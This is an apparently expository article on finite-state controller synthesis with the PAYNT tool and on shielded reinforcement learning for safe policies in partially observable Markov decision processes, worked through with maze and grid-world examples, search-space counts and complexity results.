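# Controller synthesis and shielded reinforcement learning for safe policies under partial observation

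## Safe policies under partial observation: the problem and the test scenarios

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its environment. It suits problems such as steering a rover with a noisy position sensor, or getting a robot past a pursuer that it can see only at close range. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation, which several states may share. A policy chooses each action based on what the agent has observed so far. A safe policy keeps the agent out of states the designer has marked as bad.

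One way to get such a policy is controller synthesis, in which a tool takes a complete model and a formal requirement and searches a finite set of small controllers for one that meets the requirement. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2022) does this with a tool called PAYNT. The other way is shielded reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error while a component called a shield blocks actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges et al., 2022) combines shields with modern deep learning algorithms.

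### A maze in which memory matters

A POMDP consists of finite sets of states, actions and observations, a starting distribution, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a, and a function O(s) for the observation in each state. It usually also has a reward or cost for each action.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use a maze of eleven cells:

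```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The agent observes only which directions are open. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike because each is a passage running north and south. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are traps.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 6 or 8 and cannot tell which. South leads into a trap from either cell, so it must go north. But a policy without memory has to do the same thing in cell 7, where the only way to the goal is south. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a policy that sometimes goes south in the passage risks a trap on the first move, and one that never does can't reach cell 10.

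One bit of memory is enough. A finite-state controller (FSC) has a fixed set of memory nodes, a starting node, and two functions: γ(n, z) gives the action in node n on observation z, and δ(n, z) gives the next node. A k-FSC has k nodes, so a 1-FSC has no memory. The following 2-FSC, which starts in node A, solves the maze:

| Observation | In node A | In node B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage (6, 7, 8) | north, stay in A | south, stay in B |
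| Corridor (2, 4) | east, stay in A | west, stay in B |
| Left corner (1) | east, go to A | east, go to A |
| Right corner (5) | west, go to B | west, go to B |
| Junction (3) | south, go to B | south, go to B |

From either starting cell the agent climbs, walks to the junction and comes down the middle in node B, five moves in all.

Fixing the controller removes all choices and leaves a purely probabilistic process, the induced Markov chain. Its states are pairs of a maze cell and a memory node. The chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability P(s′ | s, γ(n, O(s))) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and with probability zero otherwise. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Then (6, A) leads to (1, A) with probability 0.9 and back to itself with probability 0.1. Model checking means computing properties of such a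 chain directly, without sampling runs. Here the probability of ever entering a trap is 0, the probability of reaching the goal is 1, and the expected number of steps is 5/0.9, or about 5.6.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) gives the usual definition of a policy as a function from whole observation histories to actions. Such a function need not be compact, and the chain it induces is infinite because every history makes a new state.

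A more economical summary of the history is the belief, the probability distribution over states that the history implies. After action a and observation z, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / Pr(z | b, a), if O(s′) = z, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all states s. The belief support discards the numbers and keeps only the set of states that the agent might be in. An agent that thinks cells 6 and 8 equally likely has the same support, {6, 8}, as one that gives cell 6 a probability of 0.9.

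### Probability one and probability thresholds

A reach-avoid specification consists of a set of bad states and a set of goal states. A policy satisfies the specification, and is called winning, if it enters the bad states with probability zero and reaches the goal with probability one. The winning region is the set of belief supports from which a winning policy exists. Reaching the goal with probability one is slightly weaker than certainty, because the agent could in principle slip forever on the slippery floor, although this has probability zero. The specification also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

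A quantitative specification instead sets a threshold or an objective to optimize. In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017), Junges, Jansen and colleagues require the probability of reaching the goal without first entering a bad state to exceed some λ below 1. PAYNT accepts several such constraints together with one objective, such as minimizing expected cost. In the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a satellite must avoid collisions with probability 0.995, a typical threshold.

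A policy can reach the goal with high probability and still be unsafe. Suppose the start of the maze is changed so that the agent is in cell 7 with probability 0.98 and in cells 6 and 8 with probability 0.01 each. An agent that simply heads south reaches the goal with probability 0.98 and otherwise walks into a trap, which satisfies a threshold of 0.95. A reward-maximiser would also prefer this policy if the goal gives a reward of 1, discounted by 5 per cent per step, and traps carry no penalty. Heading south then has an expected reward of about 0.93, compared with about 0.84 for the safe 2-FSC, which first climbs to the junction to find out where it is. Over a hundred runs, the southbound agent has only a 13 per cent chance of never hitting a trap.

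Penalties can shift this trade-off, but designers have to choose them well, and rare accidents barely change the average reward. In Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' grid scenarios, the shield blocked moves that had a very low probability of causing a collision. The unshielded learner was rarely penalized for such moves, so learners earned similar average rewards with and without the shield.

The success figure also doesn't show whether the agent crashed or was still wandering in the remaining runs. A reach-avoid specification requires the agent both to reach a goal and to avoid bad states, because an agent that never moves is safe but useless. Synthesis can enforce a hard safety constraint as well as soft thresholds. A designer can cap the probability of entering a bad state at zero and optimise cost subject to that cap, but has to write the cap into the specification.

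### What information each method needs

Synthesis needs the full model, including its probabilities, because a controller's computed value depends on them. If the chance of slipping is 0.5 instead of the modelled 0.1, the 2-FSC takes 10 steps on average, not the predicted 5.6. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement somewhat by searching for one policy that performs well enough in every environment in a given set. Someone still has to describe that set, and the guarantee covers only the environments in it.

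The same change in slipperiness does not affect the reach-avoid result: the controller still avoids the traps and reaches the goal with probability one. Junges, Jansen and Seshia proved that, in general, whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, and the supports evolve according to which transitions are possible, regardless of their probabilities. A shield therefore needs no probabilities or rewards, only the graph of possible transitions, the observation for each state, and the lists of bad and goal states.

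For a full reach-avoid guarantee, Carr and colleagues require the graph to contain exactly the transitions of the real environment. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the graph may contain extra transitions, which at worst make the shield too cautious. Extra transitions are dangerous when the agent must also reach a goal, because the supposed route may depend on a transition that does not exist. A missing transition undermines either guarantee.

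Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no model. The agent only has to act and receive observations and rewards, but it learns which actions are harmful by taking them. A shielded learner uses the graph to stay safe and learns everything else through interaction, including any preference for short or low-penalty routes.

### How hard the problems are

The most general question is whether some policy for a given POMDP succeeds with more than a given probability. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every POMDP. Their proof also covers approximate versions of the problem and models in which the aim is to avoid certain states. No general algorithm can therefore find an optimal policy for every POMDP, and such a policy may need infinite memory. Researchers have since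 found restricted classes of POMDPs that are easier to solve. For one class, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that approximates the best probability of reaching a goal to any precision, but in triply exponential time.

The problem becomes decidable when the policy must succeed with probability one. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, completed the proof that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, and reach-avoid specifications fall in the same class. Both can therefore be solved in time exponential in the size of the model, but not in polynomial time. The exponential growth comes from the number of belief supports, which is finite, unlike the number of beliefs, but can reach nearly 2ⁿ in a POMDP with n states. Obstacle, a grid scenario with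 37 states, has about 1.1 billion belief supports. Chatterjee and colleagues also showed that a winning policy can need an exponential amount of memory, so a failed search among small controllers does not prove that the task is impossible. However, as *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes, it is undecidable in general whether policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one.

Synthesis tools avoid undecidability by fixing the size of the controller. For deterministic FSCs, which never randomise, the problem is then NP-complete. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that a proposed controller can be checked quickly by solving a system of linear equations to compute its cost. However, no known method always finds a good controller quickly. The difficulty lies in the number of candidates.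 The eleven-cell maze admits 48 deterministic controllers with one node, about 2.4 million with two and about 1.6 trillion with three.

Randomised controllers can do more than deterministic ones with the same memory. In the maze, cells 2 and 4 look alike but require opposite moves. An agent that starts in either upper corner can reach the goal without memory by tossing a coin in these cells, but no deterministic 1-FSC can reach it from both corners. Randomised controllers are harder to find because each action probability is an unknown, and transition probabilities can contain products of unknowns. For example, a transition might have probability 0.6 · p · q, where p is the probability of picking an action and q the probability of keeping the current memory node.

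Finding the best randomised FSC of fixed size is complete for the class ETR, named after the existential theory of the reals. According to *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020), this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PAYNT avoids a continuous search by considering only deterministic controllers, which are also easier to debug because their choices are reproducible.

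These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. In the satellite example of *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, a solver found a randomised memoryless policy in about 20 seconds. Finding a policy with memory size five took about five minutes on a model of 288,000 states, and its trajectories were half as long on average.

### The six grid scenarios

Much of the experimental evidence on shielding comes from six small grid worlds. Junges and colleagues adapted them from earlier benchmarks for their work on almost-sure reachability, and Carr and colleagues then used them for learning. The sizes below are for the versions in the learning experiments.

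| Scenario | Goal | Danger | What the agent observes | States | Belief supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade | Reach an escape door | A faster robot catches the agent | Surroundings within radius 2; the whole grid if it scans instead of moving | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves | The robot escapes through one of two exits | Surroundings within radius 1, plus a corridor in the centre | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
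| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner | Patrolling robots catch the agent | Partial information on the patrols, within radius 3 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Refuel | Drive a rover from corner to corner | An obstacle on the diagonal; an empty battery | Noisy readings of position and battery level | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze | Fixed traps | Only whether the current cell is a trap or the exit | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
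| Rocks | Bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone | Picking up a dangerous rock | A rock's type, once the agent samples it from a neighbouring cell | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ |

The source of uncertainty differs between scenarios. In Evade, the agent can scan for information, but each scan uses up a move while the pursuer keeps approaching. The pursuer cannot enter one area of the grid. In Avoid, the robots patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds, so an agent that knows the routes can still work out where a robot might be. In Obstacle, the agent is nearly blind. Its starting cell and the length of each move are uncertain, and it has to infer where it could be from not having hit anything yet. In Refuel, the agent must plan ahead to stay safe, because there may be no safe action left by the time the battery is nearly empty.

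"Danger" is a technical label here. In Intercept the bad outcome is a missed target, and nobody gets hurt.

The scenarios also differ in their rewards, which matters for any agent that learns from reward alone. Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle give 1,000 for success, −1,000 for failure and −1 for each step. Rocks gives 10 for collecting a valuable rock, 10 for delivering it and −10 for collecting a dangerous one. Evade and Refuel give 10 for success and have no listed penalty for failure, so an agent that gets caught scores the same as one that runs out of time.

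## PAYNT on a slippery maze: how synthesis finds a finite-memory policy

Researchers at Brno University of Technology and partner universities released PAYNT (Probabilistic progrAm sYNThesizer) in 2021 as a tool for completing unfinished programs. The user writes a sketch, which is a program with holes, and gives a finite list of options for each hole. The design space is the set of all ways to fill the holes. Filling every hole produces an ordinary probabilistic program whose behaviour is a finite Markov chain, so a model checker can determine whether it meets a specification.

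*An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2025) describes a power manager for a server with a queue of requests. The manager observes only which of four bands the queue's length falls into, and for each band it sets the server to sleep, idle or active. The choice of mode for each band is a hole, as are the queue's capacity and two of the thresholds between bands, which gives 5 · 4 · 3⁴ · 10 = 16,200 possible programs. The goal is to minimise power consumption while losing at most one request on average. PAYNT's solution has a queue capacity of six and keeps the server idle in the lowest band and active in the others. Keeping the server always active with the largest queue capacity would use about 7 per cent more power.

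A computer can check 16,200 programs one at a time, but even a small POMDP can have billions of controllers, so PAYNT needs ways to rule out many candidates at once.

Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted PAYNT to POMDPs in 2022. The user now supplies a POMDP without holes, and PAYNT creates the holes itself from the memory nodes and observations, as Gyselová (2022) describes in *Controlling Autonomous Systems Based on Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In the simplest arrangement, each pair of a node and an observation has one hole, and each option for filling it is an action and a next node. Filling all the holes therefore fixes the functions γ and δ of a deterministic finite-state controller.

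### Sixty-nine billion controllers for eleven cells

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain their method on a slippery maze with eleven states and six observations. These fit the floor plan of the earlier maze, whose cell numbers are used again here:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The goal is still cell 10, but cells 9 and 11 are now harmless dead ends. The agent starts in any of the ten non-goal cells with equal probability. As before, a move succeeds with probability 0.9. The dead ends add a sixth observation to the earlier five: left corner (1), corridor (2 and 4), junction (3), right corner (5) and passage (6, 7 and 8).

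The task is to minimise the expected number of steps to the goal. This implicitly requires the controller to reach the goal with probability one, because otherwise the expected number of steps is infinite.

Macák (2023), in *Improving Synthesis of Finite State Controllers for POMDPs Using Belief Space Approximation*, gives an upper bound on the number of controllers with a set N of memory nodes:

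(|Act| · |N|)^(|N| · |Z|)

Here Act is the set of actions and Z the set of observations. The base is the number of options for each hole, and the exponent is the number of holes. With four actions and six observations, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 memoryless controllers. Two nodes give 8¹², or about 69 billion, and three give 12¹⁸, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁹. The earlier counts for this floor plan were much smaller because they left out moves into walls.

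A user who knows something about the task can shrink the design space by hand. Gyselová did this by restricting which memory node may follow which. In one version, the controller has to step through its nodes in a fixed circle, so its memory can only count steps. On a four-by-four grid with one bad cell, circular controllers with five nodes reached the target with probability 0.92, the same as unrestricted ones, and PAYNT found them about 2,000 times faster. But the same restriction can exclude every good controller for another task. On a 14-cell maze, the best circular controller with three nodes took 31.5 steps on average, while the best unrestricted one took 7.4.

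### Ruling out a family of controllers at once

PAYNT's main search method, abstraction refinement, works on families of controllers. A family is defined by the options still open for each hole. For each family, PAYNT first solves an easier problem in which the policy can choose actions based on the agent's actual cell. This full-sight policy can go east in cell 2 and west in cell 4, which no controller in the family can do within one memory node because the two cells look the same.

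The easier problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose states are fully visible. Model checkers solve MDPs efficiently. Every controller in the family is also one of the full-sight policies, so its probability of reaching the goal must lie between the worst and the best that full sight allows:

P_min(full sight) ≤ P(controller) ≤ P_max(full sight)

Suppose the specification requires the agent to reach the goal with probability at least λ. PAYNT then proceeds as follows:

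1. Compute the best full-sight policy for the family and its probability of reaching the goal.
2. If this probability is below λ, discard the whole family, since no controller in it can do better.
3. If the probability is high enough and the policy is consistent, accept it. Consistent means that it makes the same choice in all cells that look alike, given the same memory node, so it is a real controller.
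4. Otherwise, pick a hole for which the policy used conflicting options. Split the family so that these options fall into different subfamilies, and repeat the procedure on each.

PAYNT can also compute the worst full-sight policy. If even that policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ, every controller in the family meets the requirement.

In the maze, λ is 1, and the search begins with the family of all 4,096 memoryless controllers. The best full-sight policy takes the shortest route from every cell and reaches the goal with probability 1, so PAYNT can't discard the family yet. But the policy is inconsistent, because it goes east in one corridor cell and west in the other, and north in the outer passages and south in the middle one.

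Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the corridor is the more significant inconsistency. Splitting on it gives three subfamilies:

| Choice in the corridor | Controllers | Starting cells that can reach the goal | Best probability with full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1,024 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | 0.6 |
| West | 1,024 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 | 0.6 |
| North or south | 2,048 | 3, 7 | 0.2 |

If the agent always goes east in the corridor, for example, it can never return to the junction from the right side of the maze. The bounds for all three subfamilies are below 1, so PAYNT can discard them. Solving four small MDPs has shown that no memoryless controller works.

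The choice of where to split has a large effect on the length of the search. The 2025 version of PAYNT gives each inconsistent hole h a score. It first values each action a in state s by the prospects of the states to which it may lead:

v(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value that the MDP solution has already supplied for s′. Let v(s, h) be the difference between the highest and lowest v(s, a) among the actions in s that correspond to the conflicting options. The score of the hole is then

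v(h) = Σ EV(s) · v(s, h)

where EV(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the full-sight policy. A hole scores highly if the conflicting options have very different consequences in states that the agent often visits. With this rule and other improvements, the time PAYNT needed for a maze benchmark with 9.4 million candidates fell from 3,028 seconds to under one second, as Andriushchenko and colleagues report.

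PAYNT finds the best controller by tightening the requirement each time it finds an acceptable one. Once it has a controller that takes 10 steps on average, it looks only for controllers that take fewer. It never has to revisit a discarded family, because that family already failed a weaker requirement. When no families remain, the best controller found so far is the best in the design space.

When there are several constraints, PAYNT solves the MDP separately for each and discards the family if any of them cannot be satisfied even with full observation of the state. If each constraint can be met on its own, but by different policies, PAYNT splits the family on the hole where these policies disagree most.

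### Learning from one failed controller

The MDP for a family contains every option that any of its members might use, so it can have many more reachable states than the Markov chain of a single controller and take longer to solve. PAYNT's other method checks individual controllers. If one fails, the method looks for a small part of that controller's behaviour that is enough to explain the failure. Every other controller that shares this part must fail too.

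To illustrate this, Andriushchenko and colleagues change the maze so that the agent always starts in cell 1 and controllers may not choose west in the right corner. That leaves 4⁵ · 3 = 3,072 memoryless controllers. Suppose PAYNT tests one that goes east in the left corner, the corridor and the junction. The agent walks along the top row to the right corner, from which it can't return without going west. The controller's choices in the right corner, a passage or a dead end therefore don't matter, so after checking this one controller, PAYNT can remove all 3 · 4 · 4 = 48 that make the same three choices along the top row.

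The general method uses the induced Markov chain of the failed controller F. PAYNT selects a set C of its states and builds a smaller chain. It adds two artificial end states, s⊤ for success and s⊥ for failure, and sets the transitions P′ as follows:

- P′(s) = P^F(s), if s is in C
- P′(s) = [s⊤ ↦ ub(s), s⊥ ↦ 1 − ub(s)], if s is outside C but directly reachable from it
- P′(s) = [s ↦ 1], if s is s⊤ or s⊥

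P^F(s) is the set of transitions that leave s in the original chain. The bound ub(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s with full sight in the current family. So the small chain follows the failed controller inside C and uses the best possible continuation once the agent leaves C. If the probability of reaching the goal or s⊤ is still below λ, C is a counterexample.

In the maze, C consists of cells 1 to 4. The only way out of C is into cell 5, where ub is 0, so the small chain succeeds with probability 0. Only the choices for the left corner, the corridor and the junction matter.

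PAYNT can safely remove every controller with these choices because they all behave identically inside C, and none can do better outside C than the bound allows. The bound also lets PAYNT remove more controllers at once. Without it, PAYNT would have to treat leaving C as success, so C would have to include the right corner as well. If the tested controller bumps into a wall there, the counterexample would cover only the 16 controllers that do the same, instead of 48.

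Smaller counterexamples remove more controllers, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so PAYNT uses a greedy procedure. It starts with no relevant holes and adds the holes for one reachable state at a time until the small chain proves the failure. PAYNT represents the remaining controllers with a logical formula. In the example, it adds a clause that forbids the combination of east in the left corner, the corridor and the junction. An SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy such formulas, then proposes the next candidate.

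PAYNT can alternate between the two methods. It examines a family by abstraction refinement, and if the result is inconclusive, it uses the bounds just computed to look for counterexamples for a limited time before it splits the family. The time limit is

τ_AR · (η_CE / η_AR) − τ_CE

where τ_AR and τ_CE are the times spent so far on abstraction refinement and counterexamples, and η_AR and η_CE are the numbers of controllers that each has removed per unit of time. If counterexamples have been twice as productive, they receive twice as much time in total.

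The benefit depends heavily on the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, for two-node controllers in a version of Refuel, two rounds of counterexamples cut the number of abstraction steps from about 76,000 to 61. In the 2022 experiments, combining the methods did not help on most models, but it was essential on a large slippery grid, where the family's MDP was 15 times the size of a single controller's Markov chain.

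### Adding memory at two observations

The search so far has shown that the slippery maze needs memory, but not how much or where. The simplest approach is to try all two-node controllers, then all three-node controllers, and so on. Macák notes that this is useful for small memories because values found in one round help prune the next, but the number of controllers grows exponentially, so the search soon becomes infeasible.

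PAYNT's alternative, memory injection, adds memory to one observation at a time. A function μ(z) gives the number of memory nodes for observation z. If only the corridor has two nodes, the controller has seven holes instead of the twelve in a full two-node controller. If the controller would move to a node that doesn't exist for the next observation, it uses the initial node instead.

PAYNT also uses the failed search to estimate where memory would help. If it found no acceptable controller, it adds memory at the observation with the most significant inconsistency in the full-sight policy. If it found one, it looks for observations where that controller and the full-sight policy choose different actions. It then estimates how much the controller would gain from the full-sight policy's action and how often the opportunity arises.

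However, extra memory creates duplicate controllers. A controller that goes east in the corridor in node 0 and west in node 1 has a mirror image with the two nodes swapped. Both behave identically, so checking both wastes time. Symmetry reduction removes west from the options for node 0 and east from those for node 1.

Separating the options also helps the next round of memory injection. If both nodes offered both directions, the full-sight policy could still go east in cell 2 and west in cell 4 without changing nodes. The corridor would look as inconsistent as before, and PAYNT might add more memory there. With the options separated, the policy does better if it arrives in cell 4 in node 1, where west is available. The remaining inconsistency becomes less significant, and other observations can move to the top of the list.

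The search on the maze takes three rounds. The counts below include all remaining combinations of actions and next nodes.

| Round | Observations with two nodes | Options removed by symmetry reduction | Controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 4,096 | No controller reaches the goal with probability one |
| 2 | Corridor | West in node 0, east in node 1 | 1,179,648 | No controller reaches the goal with probability one |
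| 3 | Corridor and passage | Also south in node 0 and north in node 1 of the passage | 5,308,416 | Optimal controller |

The second round fails because the controller can still use only one action at the passage. If that action is north, the agent can never enter the goal from cell 7. If it is south, an agent that starts in an outer passage or a dead end stays there forever. PAYNT therefore adds memory at the passage, and the third round succeeds. The design space in that round is about 13,000 times smaller than that of all two-node controllers.

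The 2-FSC from the earlier maze, with node A as node 0 and node B as node 1, is one controller that fits the remaining options. It needs one more rule, to go north in a dead end and stay in node A. Only the corridor and the passage require different actions in its two nodes, and these are the observations to which PAYNT added memory.

If every move succeeded, this controller would need 4.3 moves on average, only slightly more than the 3.9 a full-sight policy would need. The difference comes from two starting cells, each of which adds two moves. From cell 4, the agent first goes east to the corner, and from cell 7, it first goes north to the junction.

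Andriushchenko and colleagues report an optimal value of 7.17 expected steps and state that no further memory can improve it. This figure doesn't match the slip rate they give. If each move succeeds with probability 0.9, making an average of 4.3 successful moves takes 4.3/0.9 steps, or about 4.8. A success probability of 0.6 would give 7.17, so the published value may come from a more slippery version of the maze. The first two rounds fail at any slip rate, as long as moves sometimes succeed.

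Memory can matter more in other models. In Hallway, a navigation model with 61 states, the best memoryless controller took 18.5 steps on average. Adding one node reduced this to about 16, and a search of full three-node controllers found one that took 14.9. An earlier method based on mixed-integer linear programming needed 14 additional nodes to reach about 15.1, but the comparison is inexact because the two methods treat delayed rewards differently.

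### Shortcuts that give up completeness

A search is complete if it either finds the best controller in the design space or proves that no controller there meets the specification. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that combining abstraction refinement with counterexamples gives a complete search. PAYNT discards a family only if even seeing the full state couldn't produce an acceptable improvement, and a counterexample removes only controllers that fail to improve on the current best. PAYNT therefore can't remove the optimum before finding a controller with the same value. The search must also end, because every split produces smaller families and a family with a single controller has no inconsistent choices left to split on.

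This proof covers only one finite design space, so a better controller may exist with more memory. Sometimes the full-sight bound rules this out. In a small grid model called Grid-av 4-0, PAYNT added four memory nodes and found a controller that reached the target with probability 0.93. This equalled the full-sight bound, so no policy with any amount of memory could do better.

The default settings in the 2022 experiments traded completeness for speed. One shortcut, incomplete refinement, fixes the full-sight policy's choices wherever they are consistent and wherever the observation identifies the state. For the inconsistent holes, it keeps only the options that the policy used. In the memoryless maze, it would drop, without testing, the subfamily that goes north or south in the corridor.

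That would do no harm in the maze, but the full-sight policy isn't always a good guide. Its actions are chosen with the state already visible, so gathering information has no benefit. A controller with limited sight may benefit from a detour that reveals where the agent is, and incomplete refinement can remove the option needed to take that detour.

A similar shortcut lets a counterexample rule out more controllers. PAYNT ignores a hole if the full-sight policy is consistent there and the failed controller made the same choice. In the example with 3,072 controllers, PAYNT then ignores the left corner and removes 192 controllers instead of 48. All 192 fail, because an agent that doesn't go east from cell 1 never leaves the left-hand column. In general, though, the extra controllers aren't guaranteed to fail.

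Andriushchenko and colleagues considered incomplete search essential for models with many observations and actions. On their drone models, complete search failed to find a good controller. They saw incomplete search discard an important solution in only one case, a noisy grid where complete search raised the best probability from 0.92 to 0.93.

Symmetry reduction is safe the first time PAYNT applies it, but repeated use can remove the optimum. The names of the two nodes are interchangeable until PAYNT rules out west in node 0 of the corridor. If it then rules out south in node 0 of the passage, it excludes any controller that has to go east in the corridor and south in the passage in the same node. The maze doesn't need such a controller, but other problems might.

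In a Refuel model with 208 states, the default search added eight memory nodes and reached a success probability of 0.63, while a search of full two-node controllers without symmetry reduction reached 0.67. But on one maze model, PAYNT without symmetry reduction kept adding memory because of the same observation and never found the optimal controller. Macák later used a different rule for placing memory and found that symmetry reduction didn't help.

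None of these shortcuts weakens the guarantee for a controller that PAYNT returns, because the model checker still computes the controller's value from the full Markov chain. However, the user no longer gets a proof that no better controller exists or, after a failed search, that no acceptable one exists.

### Coloured MDPs

The 2025 version of PAYNT represents both program sketches and POMDP controllers as coloured MDPs. A coloured MDP is a triple (M, Δ, κ), where M is an ordinary MDP, Δ is the design space, and the colouring κ labels every action in every state with the hole values it requires. For each complete filling of the holes, exactly one action in each state must have a matching label, so choosing a filling removes all other actions and leaves a Markov chain.

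For a POMDP, the states of M are pairs (s, n) of a POMDP state and a memory node, and the actions are pairs (a, n′) of a POMDP action and a next node. The colour of (a, n′) in (s, n) represents the decision to take action a and move to node n′ after observing O(s) in node n. Going east in cell 2 and going east in cell 4 have the same colour if the memory nodes also match. A policy is consistent if it never uses two different colours for the same hole. Ignoring the colours gives the full-sight problem, so the bounds and the splitting procedure work the same way for any problem in this form.

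In a program sketch, one action may depend on several holes. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with a counter x that ranges from 2 to 6. One hole sets a threshold of 3 or 4, and another sets a step size of 1 or 2. If x is at or below the threshold, the program increases it by the step size with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If x is above the threshold, the program decreases it by the step size. At x = 4 the result depends on both holes, so the MDP has four actions there, one for each combination of threshold and step size. At every other value of x the threshold makes no difference, so the MDP needs only two actions, one for each step size.

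A coloured MDP always has a finite design space, whereas a POMDP by itself allows infinitely many policies. The colours can also express restrictions that a single POMDP cannot, such as when two agents have to meet on a grid without communicating. In that case, each hole belongs to one agent and depends only on that agent's observation and memory, so in a consistent policy neither agent can use what the other sees.

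## A maze with two constraints: what exhaustive search can prove and where it stops

The slippery maze gave PAYNT one objective, to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested it on a version with two constraints that pull in different directions. One cell is the goal, two are traps in which the agent gets stuck, and the agent starts in any of the others with equal probability. As before, it sees only the walls next to it, and its moves sometimes fail. Some cells are yellow and contain coins, while others are red and count as dangerous. PAYNT has to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, subject to two conditions:

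- The expected number of visits to yellow cells is at least 10.
- The expected number of visits to red cells is below 7.

An agent that heads straight for the goal collects too few coins. Staying near the middle column helps it avoid the traps but conflicts with the limit on red cells.

| Memory nodes | Controllers | Best probability of reaching the goal | Yellow visits | Red visits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
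| 1 or 2 | – | No controller meets both conditions | – | – | Proof within 1 second |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.943 | 10.84 | 6 | Found in 42 seconds; search complete after two and a half minutes |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.946 so far | 10.002 | 6.02 | Found in about 9 minutes; 8 per cent covered after 30 minutes |

In the three-node search, PAYNT covered an average of 2.7 billion controllers per second, which is possible only because it discards whole families of them at a time.

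The four-node controller first moves the agent to one of the yellow top corners, which the agent can recognise. The agent then moves back and forth along the top row to collect coins. Four nodes are too few to count to ten, so the controller uses the slippery floor as a timer. While moving back and forth, the agent has a chance of around 20 per cent of ending up in the middle cell, and on average this takes long enough to satisfy the coin condition. The controller uses its memory to determine when to head for the goal.

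### What each result proves

These searches support three claims of different strength:

| Claim | Three-node controller | Four-node controller |
|---|---|---|
| It meets both conditions and reaches the goal with the stated probability | Proved | Proved |
| No controller of the same size does better | Proved | Unknown after 30 minutes |
| No policy of any kind does better | False | Unknown |

PAYNT proves that a controller meets the specification by model checking the Markov chain it induces, even if PAYNT has searched only part of the design space. But the proof covers only what the specification contains. The limits on yellow and red cells apply to averages, so a single run can cross red cells far more than seven times. The specification also sets no cap on the probability of entering a trap, and about one run in eighteen never reaches the goal. The four-node controller meets the coin condition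 by a margin of only 0.002, so it could fail that condition if the modelled slip rate is slightly wrong.

PAYNT has to complete its search to prove that no controller of the same size does better. It found the best three-node controller after 42 seconds and spent the remaining time, nearly two minutes, ruling out the others. A user who had stopped the search at 42 seconds would have had the same controller without knowing it was the best.

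The 8 per cent of the four-node search space that PAYNT covered is not a random sample, so it is weak evidence about whether a better controller remains. At the same average pace, the full search would take about six hours, but the pace can change a lot depending on how hard the remaining families are to discard.

PAYNT also lets the user accept a controller within a set tolerance of the optimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this on a larger version of the power manager, with separate queues for high- and low-priority requests and 43 million candidate programs. The full search took about six and a half hours, while checking the programs one by one would have taken over a month. In seven minutes, PAYNT found a program whose power consumption was provably within 0.2 per cent of the minimum.

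A better policy may exist even after a search is complete. For example, the four-node controller outperforms the three-node one, though by only 0.003. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) notes that the best value with limited memory is only a bound on the true optimum.

### Large design spaces can be easy and small ones hard

The number of controllers is a poor predictor of search time. Andriushchenko and colleagues used PAYNT to find controllers for two agents, each with two memory nodes, that had to meet on an eight-by-eight grid without communicating. When both agents could see all adjacent obstacles and their moves never failed, there were about 10¹⁸ pairs of controllers, and PAYNT found the best pair in 15 seconds. When moves failed with probability 0.1, the search took 10 minutes.

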